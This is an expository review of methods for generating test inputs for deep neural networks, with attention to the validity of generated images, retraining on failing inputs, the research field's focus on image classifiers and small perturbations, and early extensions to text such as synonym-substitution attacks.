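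The errors on MNIST come from its plain black backgrounds. If a tool lightens the background by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the decoder redraws it as black, each background pixel has a squared error of 0.04, although the digit is still easy to read. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted.

ImageNet causes the opposite problem. Its photographs are so varied that a VAE trained on them learns to rebuild almost every kind of edge, colour and texture. It can also rebuild a meaningless patchwork of those parts, and both validators accepted every ImageNet image. DAIV used celebrity photographs as its outside collection, but these share so many features with ImageNet that no threshold separated the two well.

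Even a perfect validator of this type would miss lost labels, since a 5 that has turned into a neat 1 is easy to rebuild. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, try to deal with this by comparing each mutant with its parent. Their mutation uses CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate images between two collections. CAGFuzz translates an image into the other collection's style and back again, and the imperfect copy becomes the mutant. VGG-19, a large image classifier, then turns the parent and the mutant into lists of 4,096 features, X and Y, and the tool keeps the mutant only if

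X · Y / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) > 0.9

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96 and would pass, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.8 and would not. The check relies on a classifier that can itself be fooled. Zhang and colleagues also included VGG-19 among the networks they tested, and for that network the filter may throw away the mutants that change its features enough to cause an error.

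### Searching only among plausible images

Other tools try to avoid generating invalid images by searching a generator's latent space. SINVAD uses a VAE, whose encoder turns an MNIST digit into 400 latent numbers. The search changes these numbers one at a time, and the decoder turns the result back into an image. The main weakness, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the VAE was trained on only a sample of real images and may represent the rest badly. Some of SINVAD's images also lose their labels because one of its uses is to find images near the border between two classes, where even people are unsure.

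Feature Perturbations, the tool that Dunn, Pouget and colleagues describe in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network learns to generate images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The tool asks the generator for a new image of a given class and then changes the activations inside the generator:

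output of layer i = gᵢ(output of layer i − 1) + pᵢ

Here gᵢ is the layer's usual calculation and pᵢ is the change. The tool follows the gradient to find changes that make the classifier fail, while keeping their total size below a limit. For ImageNet it alters only the first six of the generator's 18 layers, because early layers tend to control what the objects are like and later ones control edges and colours.

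The benefit is that the tests can vary shape, position or background, which a limit on pixel changes prevents. Dunn and colleagues planted faults like that of a classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. They report that their tool detected these faults and that existing methods could not.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, people judged that about 80% of the tests had kept their label. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the figure was 54% for MNIST, 46% for SVHN and 100% for ImageNet. The generator may explain much of this difference, since the ImageNet version uses BigGAN, a much more powerful model than the ones used for digits. But SINVAD also used BigGAN for ImageNet in that study, and of the 10 images on which the assessors agreed, they judged only 6 valid. Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did worse because it doesn't keep the generator's activations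 within the range seen in training.

### Which generator works best?

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, under the same search. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. Each generator supplied 100 seeds per task. A genetic algorithm with 25 candidates then changed the latent numbers for up to 250 generations, keeping them within the range seen in training. The failures were judged by 364 people, two per image, and an image counted as valid only if both agreed.

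The table gives results for the larger of two mutation sizes. "36 of 99" means that 99 seeds led to a misclassified image and that 36 of those images were valid and kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
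| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Only about a third of the failures were confirmed as genuine. On SVHN, the diffusion model produced the most failures but the fewest genuine ones, so ranking the generators by failures alone would have put it first. The VAEs' high percentages on ImageNet are based on very few images, because the classifier initially recognised only 14 of their teddy bears and 25 of their pizzas.

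The diffusion model was clearly best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. (According to the paper's text, it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, about seven times as many.) Its architecture may not be the only reason, because Stable Diffusion had learned from a large outside collection of images before the researchers adapted it to each task, while they trained the other generators on the task's own images.

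The diffusion model was also slow, taking 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 milliseconds for the GAN. At the average number of generations, finding one failure would take about 11 minutes with the diffusion model and one second with the GAN, if each generated images one at a time. However, a person would have to look at about 14 of the GAN's failures to find a genuine one, and only two or three of the diffusion model's. If people are going to check the results, the slower generator could easily be the better choice.

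Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations harm validity or label preservation. That seems right for ImageNet but not for SVHN. On SVHN, the diffusion model produced 66 failures with smaller mutations, 15 of them genuine, and 95 with larger mutations, only 4 of them genuine.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) also suggests that staying close to familiar images helps keep tests valid. It varies a truncation level, ψ, which limits how far the latent numbers can stray from their average. With no limit (ψ = 1), the two assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST tests. They accepted 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. The gain from 11 to 20 is probably real, but the drop from 20 to 17 is too small to show that a tighter limit hurts.

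### When a perfect score means black images

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepHunter and SINVAD with two other tools, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepFault looks for neurons that tend to be active when the network makes mistakes, and changes the image to activate them. AdvGAN trains a generator to produce a harmful perturbation in a single step. The researchers ran each tool on ten separate sets of 100 correctly classified images from each collection.

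They measured the share of seeds that led to a failure and the LPIPS distance between each seed and the new image. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images, and a low value means the images look similar. Each cell gives the failure share followed by the LPIPS distance.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4%, 0.45 | 72.0%, 0.23 | 34.0%, 0.22 |
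| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.17 | 90.0%, 0.61 | 42.6%, 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 0.12 | 83.8%, 0.29 | 32.0%, 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89.0%, 0.29 | 52.3%, 0.56 | 100%, 0.94 |

SINVAD's 100% on ImageNet is worthless because the images were invalid, and some were entirely black. Mzoughi and colleagues had tried to enlarge its VAE to handle the bigger photographs, but this didn't work. The images from DeepHunter stayed closest to their seeds on ImageNet, but DeepHunter took 18 minutes per image, compared with one minute for AdvGAN, and only 2.3% of DeepHunter's images caused an error.

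The study treats a low LPIPS distance as a sign of naturalness, which is questionable. A sharp, ordinary photograph of a different pizza would score badly because it is far from the seed image, while a photograph with faint adversarial noise would score well, though no camera would produce it. The measure therefore gives better scores to tools that make small changes than to tools that create new images. It did flag SINVAD's black images, but it can't replace asking people what the images show.

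Other common measures have similar gaps. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists pixel distances, manual inspection and two statistical scores for image quality (the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance). Both scores rate a whole set of images, so a tester can't use them to check whether a particular image of a 5 still shows a 5. The survey also reports that the most common way to evaluate these tools is still to count the failures they find.

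*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead uses human judges to measure three things separately: whether the label still fits the image, how realistic the image looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often the judges are unsure about the label. It argues that cartoon-like images are poor tests even if people can recognise the object, whereas Riccio and Tonella's definition would count them as valid. The right standard depends on where the classifier will be used. A cartoon pizza is a fair test for software that sorts pictures from the internet, but less useful for a camera system in a restaurant kitchen, where one will probably never appear.

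## Does retraining on failing images make a classifier more reliable?

When an ordinary program fails a test, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it. A classifier has no such line, so researchers usually try to repair it by training it on the images it got wrong:

1. Generate images that the network mislabels.
2. Give each image the label of its seed.
3. Add these images to the training data.
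4. Retrain the network.
5. Measure its accuracy on the original test set and on generated images held back from training.

A wrong label does more harm in retraining than in testing, where it causes a false alarm. If an altered image of a house number 5 now shows a 1 but is still labelled 5, retraining on it teaches the network to read a 1 as a 5.

The images used in the last step determine what the result means:

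| Images used to measure accuracy | What a gain would show |
|---|---|
| The failing images used in retraining | The network has learned those images |
| Other altered copies of the same seeds, made with the same mutation operators | It copes better with those changes on familiar images |
| Altered copies of new seeds, made with the same operators | It copes better with those changes in general |
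| Failures found by a different kind of generator | The improvement extends to other changes |
| Failures collected in ordinary use | It makes fewer of the mistakes that users would meet |

### A hundred extra digits

Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's failing images to the 60,000 MNIST training images and retrained three handwritten-digit classifiers for five epochs (passes through the training data). In separate runs, they added 100 randomly selected images or 100 adversarial ones instead. DeepXplore's images improved average accuracy by 1% to 3% more than the alternatives did, so the paper's figure of "up to 3%" is the advantage over adding other images, not the total gain over the original network.

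The labels came from the networks' majority vote, not the seeds, which may explain some of the gain. Retraining on majority labels teaches each network to agree with the other two, so a weaker network could improve by copying two stronger ones.

The description of the experiment leaves out which images were used to measure accuracy. A gain of even 1% would be impressive on ordinary test digits, because the 100 new images made up less than 0.2% of the training data, but it would be much less surprising on images like those DeepXplore generated.

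Pei and colleagues also used failing images to find bad training data. They trained one network on ordinary MNIST and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s had the label 1. DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, and the researchers looked for the training images most similar to them. This search found 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. However, it required a network trained on clean data, which a tester with suspect data may not have. The researchers don't report how many correctly labelled digits the search wrongly flagged.

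### A gain of 77.5 points

Vekariya and colleagues retrained networks on a much larger scale. They retrained on the failing images found under one coverage criterion and tested on those found under other criteria. The table shows accuracy on the held-out failing images, averaged over the criteria.

| Collection | Gain in percentage points | Before retraining | After retraining | Failing images generated |
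|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.78 | 2.66% | 89.44% | about 163,000 |
| SVHN | 61.51 | 7.12% | 68.63% | about 262,000 |
| GTSRB | 76.81 | 1.13% | 77.94% | about 191,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.05 | 0.39% | 85.44% | about 923,000 |

The mean gain was 77.53 points, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by an average of 0.37 points.

The starting accuracy was close to zero because the fuzzer had saved only images that the network got wrong. Another network with the same overall accuracy would make partly different mistakes, so it would probably do better on these images without any retraining. If a second copy, trained from different starting weights, labelled 30% of them correctly, only the improvement beyond 30% would be due to retraining on the failing images. The experiment has no such control. It also has no network retrained on randomly fogged and blurred images, which would show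 whether searching for failures was worth the effort.

The held-out images were also closely related to the training images, because the runs for every criterion used the same pool of seeds and mutation operators. One run might blur a particular traffic sign while another added fog to it, so the retrained network could already have seen a damaged copy of that sign with its correct label. This is the second kind of test in the table of held-out sets. It gives good evidence that the networks learned to cope with changes such as fog, blur and altered brightness on familiar images, but little evidence that they would recognise a sign half hidden by a branch or a design missing from the training data.

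The small loss on the original test sets is less reassuring because the seeds came from those sets. The networks had trained on altered, correctly labelled copies of many of the test images, though not on the unaltered images.

Even so, accuracy on GTSRB fell by about 2.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the criterion. The original network had mislabelled only 38 of the 12,631 test signs, so a two-point loss adds about 250 errors and brings the total to more than seven times the original. When a classifier is already very accurate, the change in the number of errors is more informative than the change in accuracy.

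On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the original test set rose by more than 3.6 points under some criteria. The fuzzer used only correctly classified test images as seeds, so the gain must come from other test images. This makes it better evidence of a general improvement than the 77.5 points. But retraining also added altered copies of thousands of photographs that were not in the original training set of 40,000, and extra photographs often help a classifier even when nobody has searched for failures.

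The rule for choosing seeds had a large effect on the results of retraining. On CIFAR-100, TensorFuzz's rule had found failures from only about a tenth of the seeds. Retraining on those failures raised accuracy on held-out failures by about 24 points but lowered accuracy on the original test set by 42.8 points. With Equalized Sampling, which drew on almost all the seeds, accuracy rose by 84 points on held-out failures and by 3.4 points on the original test set. The choice of coverage criterion made little difference to either accuracy. Retraining on many variations of a few images can therefore make a classifier much less accurate on ordinary images, even though its accuracy on generated failures improves.

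### Choosing images for what they teach

Coverage criteria favour images that produce new activations, which may have little to do with how useful an image is for training. Sensei, a tool by Gao and colleagues that *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* cites, uses a genetic algorithm to choose which variants of the training images to train the network on. Because the variants come from training images, the test set can stay separate.

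*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also builds retraining into the search. The tool generates tests, adds them to the training data, retrains the network and measures its robustness, repeating the cycle until the network reaches a level set by the user or the testing budget runs out. Robustness here means accuracy on validation images altered by an attack. The evaluation uses two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM takes a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and brings the image back within the perturbation bound whenever a step takes it outside.

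RobOT scores tests by their loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Wang and colleagues expect tests with a higher loss to teach the network more, but some seeds produce high losses much more easily than others, so raw losses from different seeds are hard to compare. Their second score instead estimates how much further the loss could rise within the bound. For a limit of ε on each pixel, it is

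score(x) = ε × Σ|gᵢ| − Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)

where s is the seed and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at pixel i. The first sum gives the largest rise that the gradient predicts for any permitted change from the seed, and the second gives the part that the test has already achieved.

For an image with two pixels, gradients of 2 and −1, and an ε of 0.1, the first term is 0.3. A test that raises the first pixel by 0.05 has a second term of 0.1, so its score is 0.2 and the search can still make it harder. If the gradients stay the same, a test that raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1 scores zero, which means that, judging by the gradient, no permitted change would make it harder.

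For bounds that use straight-line (L2) distance, the paper simplifies the score to ε times the length of the gradient, leaving out the second term. The simplified score can stay well above zero even when the test image is already at the most damaging point on the edge of the bound, so it is a less reliable sign that the search has finished.

Wang and colleagues report a 67.02% increase in robustness on four image collections, 50.65% above the result for DeepGini, a method that prioritises inputs for which the network's class probabilities are spread most evenly. DeepGini is a useful baseline because it is also designed to pick informative tests, so the comparison doesn't rely on neuron coverage.

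RobOT's definition of robustness is stricter than a test on stored failures, because the attacks are run against the retrained network and can expose new weaknesses. But the fuzzer and the attacks both make small changes that increase the loss, so the training images closely resemble the test images. The result therefore supports RobOT as a defence against attacks of this type, but gives much less reason to expect better performance in fog.

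### Repairs that do not carry over

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested whether repairing one kind of failure also repairs others. They retrained some networks on images from DeepXplore and from SADL, a method based on surprise coverage. They gave others adversarial training with PGD, which generates new adversarial images against the current network throughout training.

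Networks retrained on coverage-guided images became more robust to the method that produced those images but not to PGD, while networks trained with PGD resisted PGD but not the coverage-guided attacks. Because Vekariya and colleagues used the same mutations for training and testing, these results are a strong reason not to treat the 77.5-point gain as a general improvement in reliability.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether training sets with higher coverage produce better networks. For each of eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they ran ten rounds of retraining, each time adding the 250 adversarial images that raised the training set's coverage most. Coverage rose, but robustness didn't rise steadily with it. All 132 correlations between their 12 measures of coverage and 11 measures of quality lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

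This result is weaker evidence against retraining than the failure to carry over, because the 2,500 added images made up only a few per cent of each training set and any benefit may have been too small to detect. Also, some of the quality measures describe how visible the changes to the adversarial images are, which is only indirectly related to the network's reliability.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion with different measures, including the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image can change before the network might label it differently. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust.

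*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeated the work of Yan and colleagues with a larger network, higher-resolution images and more test generators. Images that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than other images, and retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered images. PGD training again did not fix the failures that coverage-guided tools had found.

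Yan and colleagues had suggested that this happens because coverage-guided tools make some non-differentiable changes, which a gradient attack cannot make. But when the replication limited the tools to differentiable changes, PGD training still didn't repair the failures. The size and pattern of the changes may matter more. For example, dimming a whole image can change its pixels by far more than a typical PGD bound allows, so a network trained only within that bound has not been trained on such changes.

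A tester who expects fog can still benefit from training on fogged images. But the evidence doesn't support choosing mutations for convenience and expecting the retraining to help in other conditions.

### What independently collected failures would add

Vekariya and colleagues did not test their retrained networks on failures collected without the fuzzer. Wang and colleagues also relied on artificially altered images in their evaluations, as did Yan and colleagues. These studies therefore do not show whether retraining would reduce the errors that users encounter.

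For traffic signs, a direct test would use new photographs taken from cars in different places and weather. People would label them without seeing the network's predictions, and no one would use them as seeds or training images. Researchers would then compare the original network on these photographs with three retrained versions: one given failing images from a fuzzer, another the same number of randomly altered images, and the third the same number of other new, unaltered photographs.

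Suppose the original network gets 500 of 10,000 new photographs wrong, and the version retrained on the fuzzer's images gets 420 wrong. If the version trained on randomly altered images gets 425 wrong, nearly all the benefit came from the alterations and almost none from the search for failures. The researchers would also need to compare the mistakes image by image, because a drop from 500 to 420 could mean that retraining corrected 80 errors and caused none, or that it corrected 200 and caused 120. The second outcome could make the system more dangerous if the new errors involved stop signs.

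Such a test requires the manual labelling that these tools are meant to avoid, but researchers could use one labelled collection to compare many tools. They would have to keep it out of every search and every round of retraining, or it would gradually stop being a test on images that were new to the classifiers.

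## Why have the tools concentrated on images and small perturbations?

Nearly every experiment described so far tested an image classifier, and published research on coverage-guided testing has the same bias. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* covers 89 papers. The table shows the three datasets and three network families that appear in the most papers, though one paper can use several.

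| Dataset | Papers | Share of the 89 | Network family | Papers | Share of the 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 72% | LeNet | 50 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48 | 54% | VGG | 44 | 49% |
| ImageNet | 25 | 28% | ResNet | 41 | 46% |

All three families are convolutional image classifiers. The next most common datasets also contain images: SVHN's house numbers (16 papers), Fashion-MNIST's clothing (11) and Udacity's driving scenes (9). Text, audio and tabular data make up a small fraction.

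These counts depend on how the researchers looked for papers. They read through four software-engineering conferences and three journals, used what they found to choose search terms, and searched seven databases for work published between October 2017 and April 2025. They kept 82 of the 2,920 records returned and added seven more by following citations. The search terms combine general phrases such as "neural network" with testing phrases such as "neuron coverage", so they don't favour images, but they may miss papers that call the tested system a speech recogniser or a language model. The survey included preprints only if they had at least ten citations, which excludes much of the newest work, and it didn't cover genetic searches that don't use coverage. Riccio and Tonella also write that most test input generators target image classifiers, but they give no count.

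The survey also concludes that research on generating tests has focused mainly on adversarial testing. It gives no tally for this, but its tables are consistent with it. In them, 36 papers count the failing inputs a tool produces, while only eight examine what coverage guidance contributes.

### What makes pictures convenient

A pixel's brightness can rise from 0.50 to 0.51, and the result is still a picture. Letters have no in-between values, so Odena and Goodfellow couldn't add noise to strings when they extended TensorFuzz to text. Their tool instead deletes, inserts or replaces one random character at a time.

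Continuous inputs also make exact calculations possible. Once the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, and linear programming can find the nearest input that meets a chosen condition. Sun and colleagues used this method in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. In the miniature network described earlier, the first hidden layer computes these totals:

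4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁

For the input (0, 1), the first and third neurons are active. A tester may want to switch off the third neuron, leave the other two as they are, and keep the largest change to either input number as small as possible. The third neuron's total is negative only if x₁ exceeds x₂, so the smallest change raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by equal amounts until they meet at (0.5, 0.5). Any further step in the same direction switches the neuron off. If the inputs are pixels, both are now grey, but if 0 and 1 were codes for two words, 0.5 would not stand for any word. Sun and colleagues report that such a calculation took less than a second on average for the small digit classifiers they timed.

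Pixel distance is also a rough guide to visible change. Shifting every pixel in a photo of a dog by one or two brightness levels leaves the dog looking the same. The number of altered letters is a much worse guide to changes in a text's meaning, because changing one letter turns "the patient is now stable" into "the patient is not stable", while a faithful paraphrase may change almost every letter.

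As the dimmed road scene showed, though, a large distance doesn't mean that the subject has changed. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a dog that moves to another spot on a lawn, which changes many pixels completely but leaves the label the same. They put the usual limit for ImageNet at a straight-line distance of 3, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, that distance changes each colour value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps. They also cite an example in which a change of 22 altered what the image showed.

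Many transformations, such as rotating an image by a few degrees, brightening it or blurring it, keep its label whatever it shows, so a program can apply them without analysing the content. In source code, swapping two statements is safe only if neither depends on the other, so the tool has to analyse the program first. More realistic changes to images also take more work. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) describes a method that uses a generative network to turn sunny road scenes into snowy or rainy ones, and notes that someone has to build such a translator for each domain.

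A classifier's failures are easy to detect because two labels either match or don't. Systems that generate text need a graded measure. The survey lists word error rate for speech recognition and BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, for summaries of code. "Returns the largest item" and "finds the maximum value" could describe the same function but share only "the", so a low BLEU score doesn't prove that a summary is wrong. This helps explain why testers prefer classifiers to generators, but not why they prefer images to text, since a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative also returns one label.

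People can also check images quickly. Dunn and colleagues generated 200 tests for each of eight networks and compared the pictures before and after each change, looking for differences such as a cloudier sky. Listening to as many pairs of ten-second recordings would take nearly nine hours. To check a changed computer program, someone might have to read it carefully or run it. Quick judgements can be wrong, as the disagreements over house numbers showed, but they made it practical to check images by hand. The survey lists 18 papers that used manual checks.

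Finally, small image classifiers need little compute to run. Sun and colleagues tested ten digit classifiers on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. If one run takes a millisecond, 100,000 runs take less than two minutes, compared with almost six days if each takes five seconds. However, small text classifiers also need little compute.

### Habit and shared benchmarks

The shortage of audio studies suggests that technical convenience only partly explains the focus on images. A sound recording, like an image, is a list of numbers that a tester can change slightly, and adding faint noise doesn't change the words. A network that recognises spoken commands can also return a single label. Checking recordings takes longer than checking images, but that seems too small a disadvantage to explain such a large gap.

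Part of the reason is probably historical. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* links the first attempts at generating tests to the discovery that image classifiers are easily fooled. In 2018, Xie et al. and Sun et al. both used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the three datasets that lead the survey's count seven years later.

Once these collections became standard, researchers had good reason to keep using them, because a new tool has to outperform earlier ones and the comparison is simplest on the same images and networks. A researcher who chooses a new kind of input may have to train the networks, write new mutation operators and adapt every earlier tool used in the comparison. The survey reports that existing code is spread across different software frameworks and that no common toolkit supports them all. In 2026, Vekariya and colleagues built FuzzInsight by modifying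 DeepHunter and again tested it only on image collections.

The survey doesn't report why researchers chose their datasets, so the influence of habit is an inference. But 23 of the papers used a dataset that appears in no other paper in the survey. Some of those datasets may also contain images, but it seems that researchers do try new data and that others seldom adopt it.

### How the missing oracle favours small changes

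New images come without labels, so Sun and colleagues adopt what they describe as a pragmatic compromise. A new image x′ passes if some labelled image x satisfies both conditions:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ b

predicted label of x′ = predicted label of x

The first condition is that the two images are no more than a chosen distance b apart. If they are that close but the network gives them different labels, the new image counts as a bug. Under this definition, every bug is an adversarial example. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle focuses on such examples, and say that their coverage criteria would also work with a different oracle.

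The smaller the distance b, the safer it is to reuse the seed's label. But as Xie and colleagues describe in DeepHunter, small mutations find fewer failures, and large ones are more likely to produce meaningless images.

The trade-off is unusually easy for image classifiers because many of their failures lie very close to correctly labelled images. Sun and colleagues used a linear program to minimise the largest pixel change, and 2.4% to 21.1% of the resulting pairs of digits were still adversarial, depending on the network and the coverage criterion. Testers could therefore keep to small changes, which were least likely to make the original label wrong, and still report many failures. This is probably the main reason small perturbations became standard.

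*DeepXplore* compares several models, which allows larger changes to the input, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that such comparisons missed some errors that all the models shared and flagged some correct outputs as errors.

### Attacks and faults in ordinary use

Security testing checks whether someone can deliberately cause an error, while functional testing checks whether the system works on the inputs it will normally receive. Riccio and Tonella consider tools that change pixels more relevant to security than to functional testing, because similar corruption is hard to find in the real world unless a camera malfunctions.

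The two kinds of testing can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A mislabels 1% of the photographs its users submit, but an attacker can make it mislabel every photograph with a small change. Classifier B mislabels 5%, but an attacker succeeds on only 40%. B is better for a system that people will try to deceive, and A is better for sorting holiday pictures. A tool that counts failures within a pixel bound would rank B higher in both cases.

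Coverage doesn't close this gap. According to the survey, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation in a 2019 study between coverage based on neuron outputs and the share of natural images that a network misclassifies.

Small changes also keep the tests close to the seeds. If every photograph of a castle in the test set has a cloudy sky, a tool limited to faint noise will never test the network on a castle under a clear sky. Dunn and colleagues planted eight faults, including the castle-and-palace fault, by training networks on biased sets of images. They then recorded how often their image generator's changes visibly revealed each fault. The table shows five of the eight, with one percentage for each direction of change between the two labels.

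| Feature the network wrongly relied on | Tests that revealed it |
|---|---|
| Clear sky for "palace", cloudy sky for "castle" | 67% and 73% |
| Leaves for "orange", no leaves for "lemon" | 69% and 11% |
| Strong colours for "alp", weak colours for "volcano" | 94% and 88% |
| Handle on the right for "coffee mug", on the left for "cup" | 15% and 16% |
| Downward slope for "screwdriver", upward slope for "ballpoint pen" | 21% and 9% |

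Dunn and colleagues put the figure for existing methods at 0%, based on how those methods work and without running them on the eight networks. The argument is sound for tools with a tight pixel bound, which can't clear a cloudy sky or remove leaves, but too strong for tools with hand-made transformations. Mirroring a photograph moves a mug's handle to the other side and reverses the slope of a screwdriver, and a simple colour adjustment changes the saturation. Such changes would probably have revealed three of the eight faults, including the one that the image generator revealed most often.

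The researchers also tested whether pixel changes expose the same weaknesses as their own larger changes, which they made with an image generator. They generated both kinds of test against EfficientNet-B4, a very accurate ImageNet classifier, then gave them to two other networks whose training had made them more resistant to pixel changes. These networks correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the pixel tests, but only 27% and 24% of the tests with larger changes. Resistance to pixel changes therefore seems to offer less protection against changes in shape, position or background.

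This evidence is weaker than the gap suggests, partly because the experiment had no ordinary network of the same design as the two resistant ones. Pixel changes tailored to one network often work less well on a different design, so an ordinary network might also have labelled many of the pixel tests correctly. When the tests targeted ResNet50, which has the same design as the resistant networks, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 36% and 32% on pixel tests against 25% and 22% on generated images. Some of the generated images may also have lost their original label, which would lower the scores on them. Still, the result agrees with the retraining experiments, in which protecting a network against one kind of change often did not protect it against another.

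### Wider changes and other inputs

Testers can still use images when they are not simulating attacks. FuzzInsight has no pixel bound because Vekariya and colleagues considered such limits too closely tied to adversarial testing. The fog, rain and motion blur it adds change the whole picture by far more than most bounds allow, but drivers and cameras encounter them. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* also describes earlier work in which fog, rain and high contrast revealed faults in driving networks.

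The oracle problem remains, because someone still has to decide how much fog is too much. Hand-made changes are also limited to the conditions testers think of. For example, adding fog wouldn't change a coffee mug's handle. As with DeepHyperion's map, the number of failures doesn't measure how often the network would fail on an ordinary foggy day.

Newly collected data is a better way to answer that last question. Dunn and colleagues cite work by Recht and colleagues, who collected new images by repeating the process that produced ImageNet and found that leading classifiers did not generalise well to them. This method needs no mutations or distance limit, but it requires manual labels.

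Some early tools also worked on inputs other than images. *DeepXplore* tested malware detectors, and TensorFuzz tested a small network that generates text one character at a time.

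## What happens when the tools are applied to text, source code, speech and malware?

The search loops described so far don't depend on pixels. To use one on another kind of input, a tester needs a new way to change inputs, a way to keep them valid, and an oracle. Most such experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and the networks tested were far smaller than today's language models.

### Forbidden words from a small text generator

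Odena and Goodfellow trained a small recurrent network on a collection of Shakespeare's writing. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state. This one continued an opening string character by character. TensorFuzz edited the opening string one character at a time and kept a new string if it left the network in a hidden state far enough from those already stored.

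The only validity rule was that every character had to occur in the training text, so the opening could be gibberish. Neither of the two oracles needed labels. One flagged output that repeated a word too many times in a row, and the other flagged output that contained a forbidden word.

TensorFuzz and random search both made the network repeat words, but TensorFuzz produced six of the ten forbidden words and random search produced one. Each method had only one 24-hour run, so some of that gap could be luck. The network picks each character partly at random, and Odena and Goodfellow reset the random seed before every sample so that the same opening always gave the same continuation. With a different seed, an opening that had produced a forbidden word might not do so. The experiment shows that the network can output these words, but not how often a user would see them.

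### Replacing words with synonyms

Random character edits mostly produce misspellings. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) instead replaced whole words, using a genetic algorithm much like GenAttack, which three of them had helped develop. They attacked two small networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The other, with 83% accuracy, decided whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called textual entailment.

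Their mutation operator has four steps:

1. Pick a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions and favouring words with many close neighbours.
2. Find the eight words nearest to it in meaning, and drop any that are too far away.
3. Use a language model to score how well each remaining word fits the surrounding text, and keep the best four.
4. Run the classifier with each of the four, and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

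The second step, the synonym filter, uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. Ordinary word vectors can put "good" near "bad" because both appear in similar sentences, so Alzantot and colleagues adjusted the vectors with counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. The third step, the fluency filter, uses a language model. If the synonym filter lets through both "horrific" and "horror" as replacements for "terrible" in "terrible acting", the language model should reject "horror" because it doesn't fit before "acting".

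The population had 60 candidates and ran for up to 20 generations. A candidate's fitness was the probability of the wrong label. Crossover took each word from one parent or the other, and the four steps then replaced one more word. An attack counted as a failure if it had to change more than 20% of a review's words, or 25% of the second sentence in an entailment pair.

The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews, changing an average of 14.7% of the words, and on 70% of 500 sentence pairs. Applying the four steps greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52% of reviews. The sentences in the entailment test averaged nine words, so the limit usually allowed just two replacements. In one case, replacing only "runner" with "racer" in "a runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the network's answer from "implies" to "contradicts".

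Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated each altered review's similarity to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the paper describes as a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

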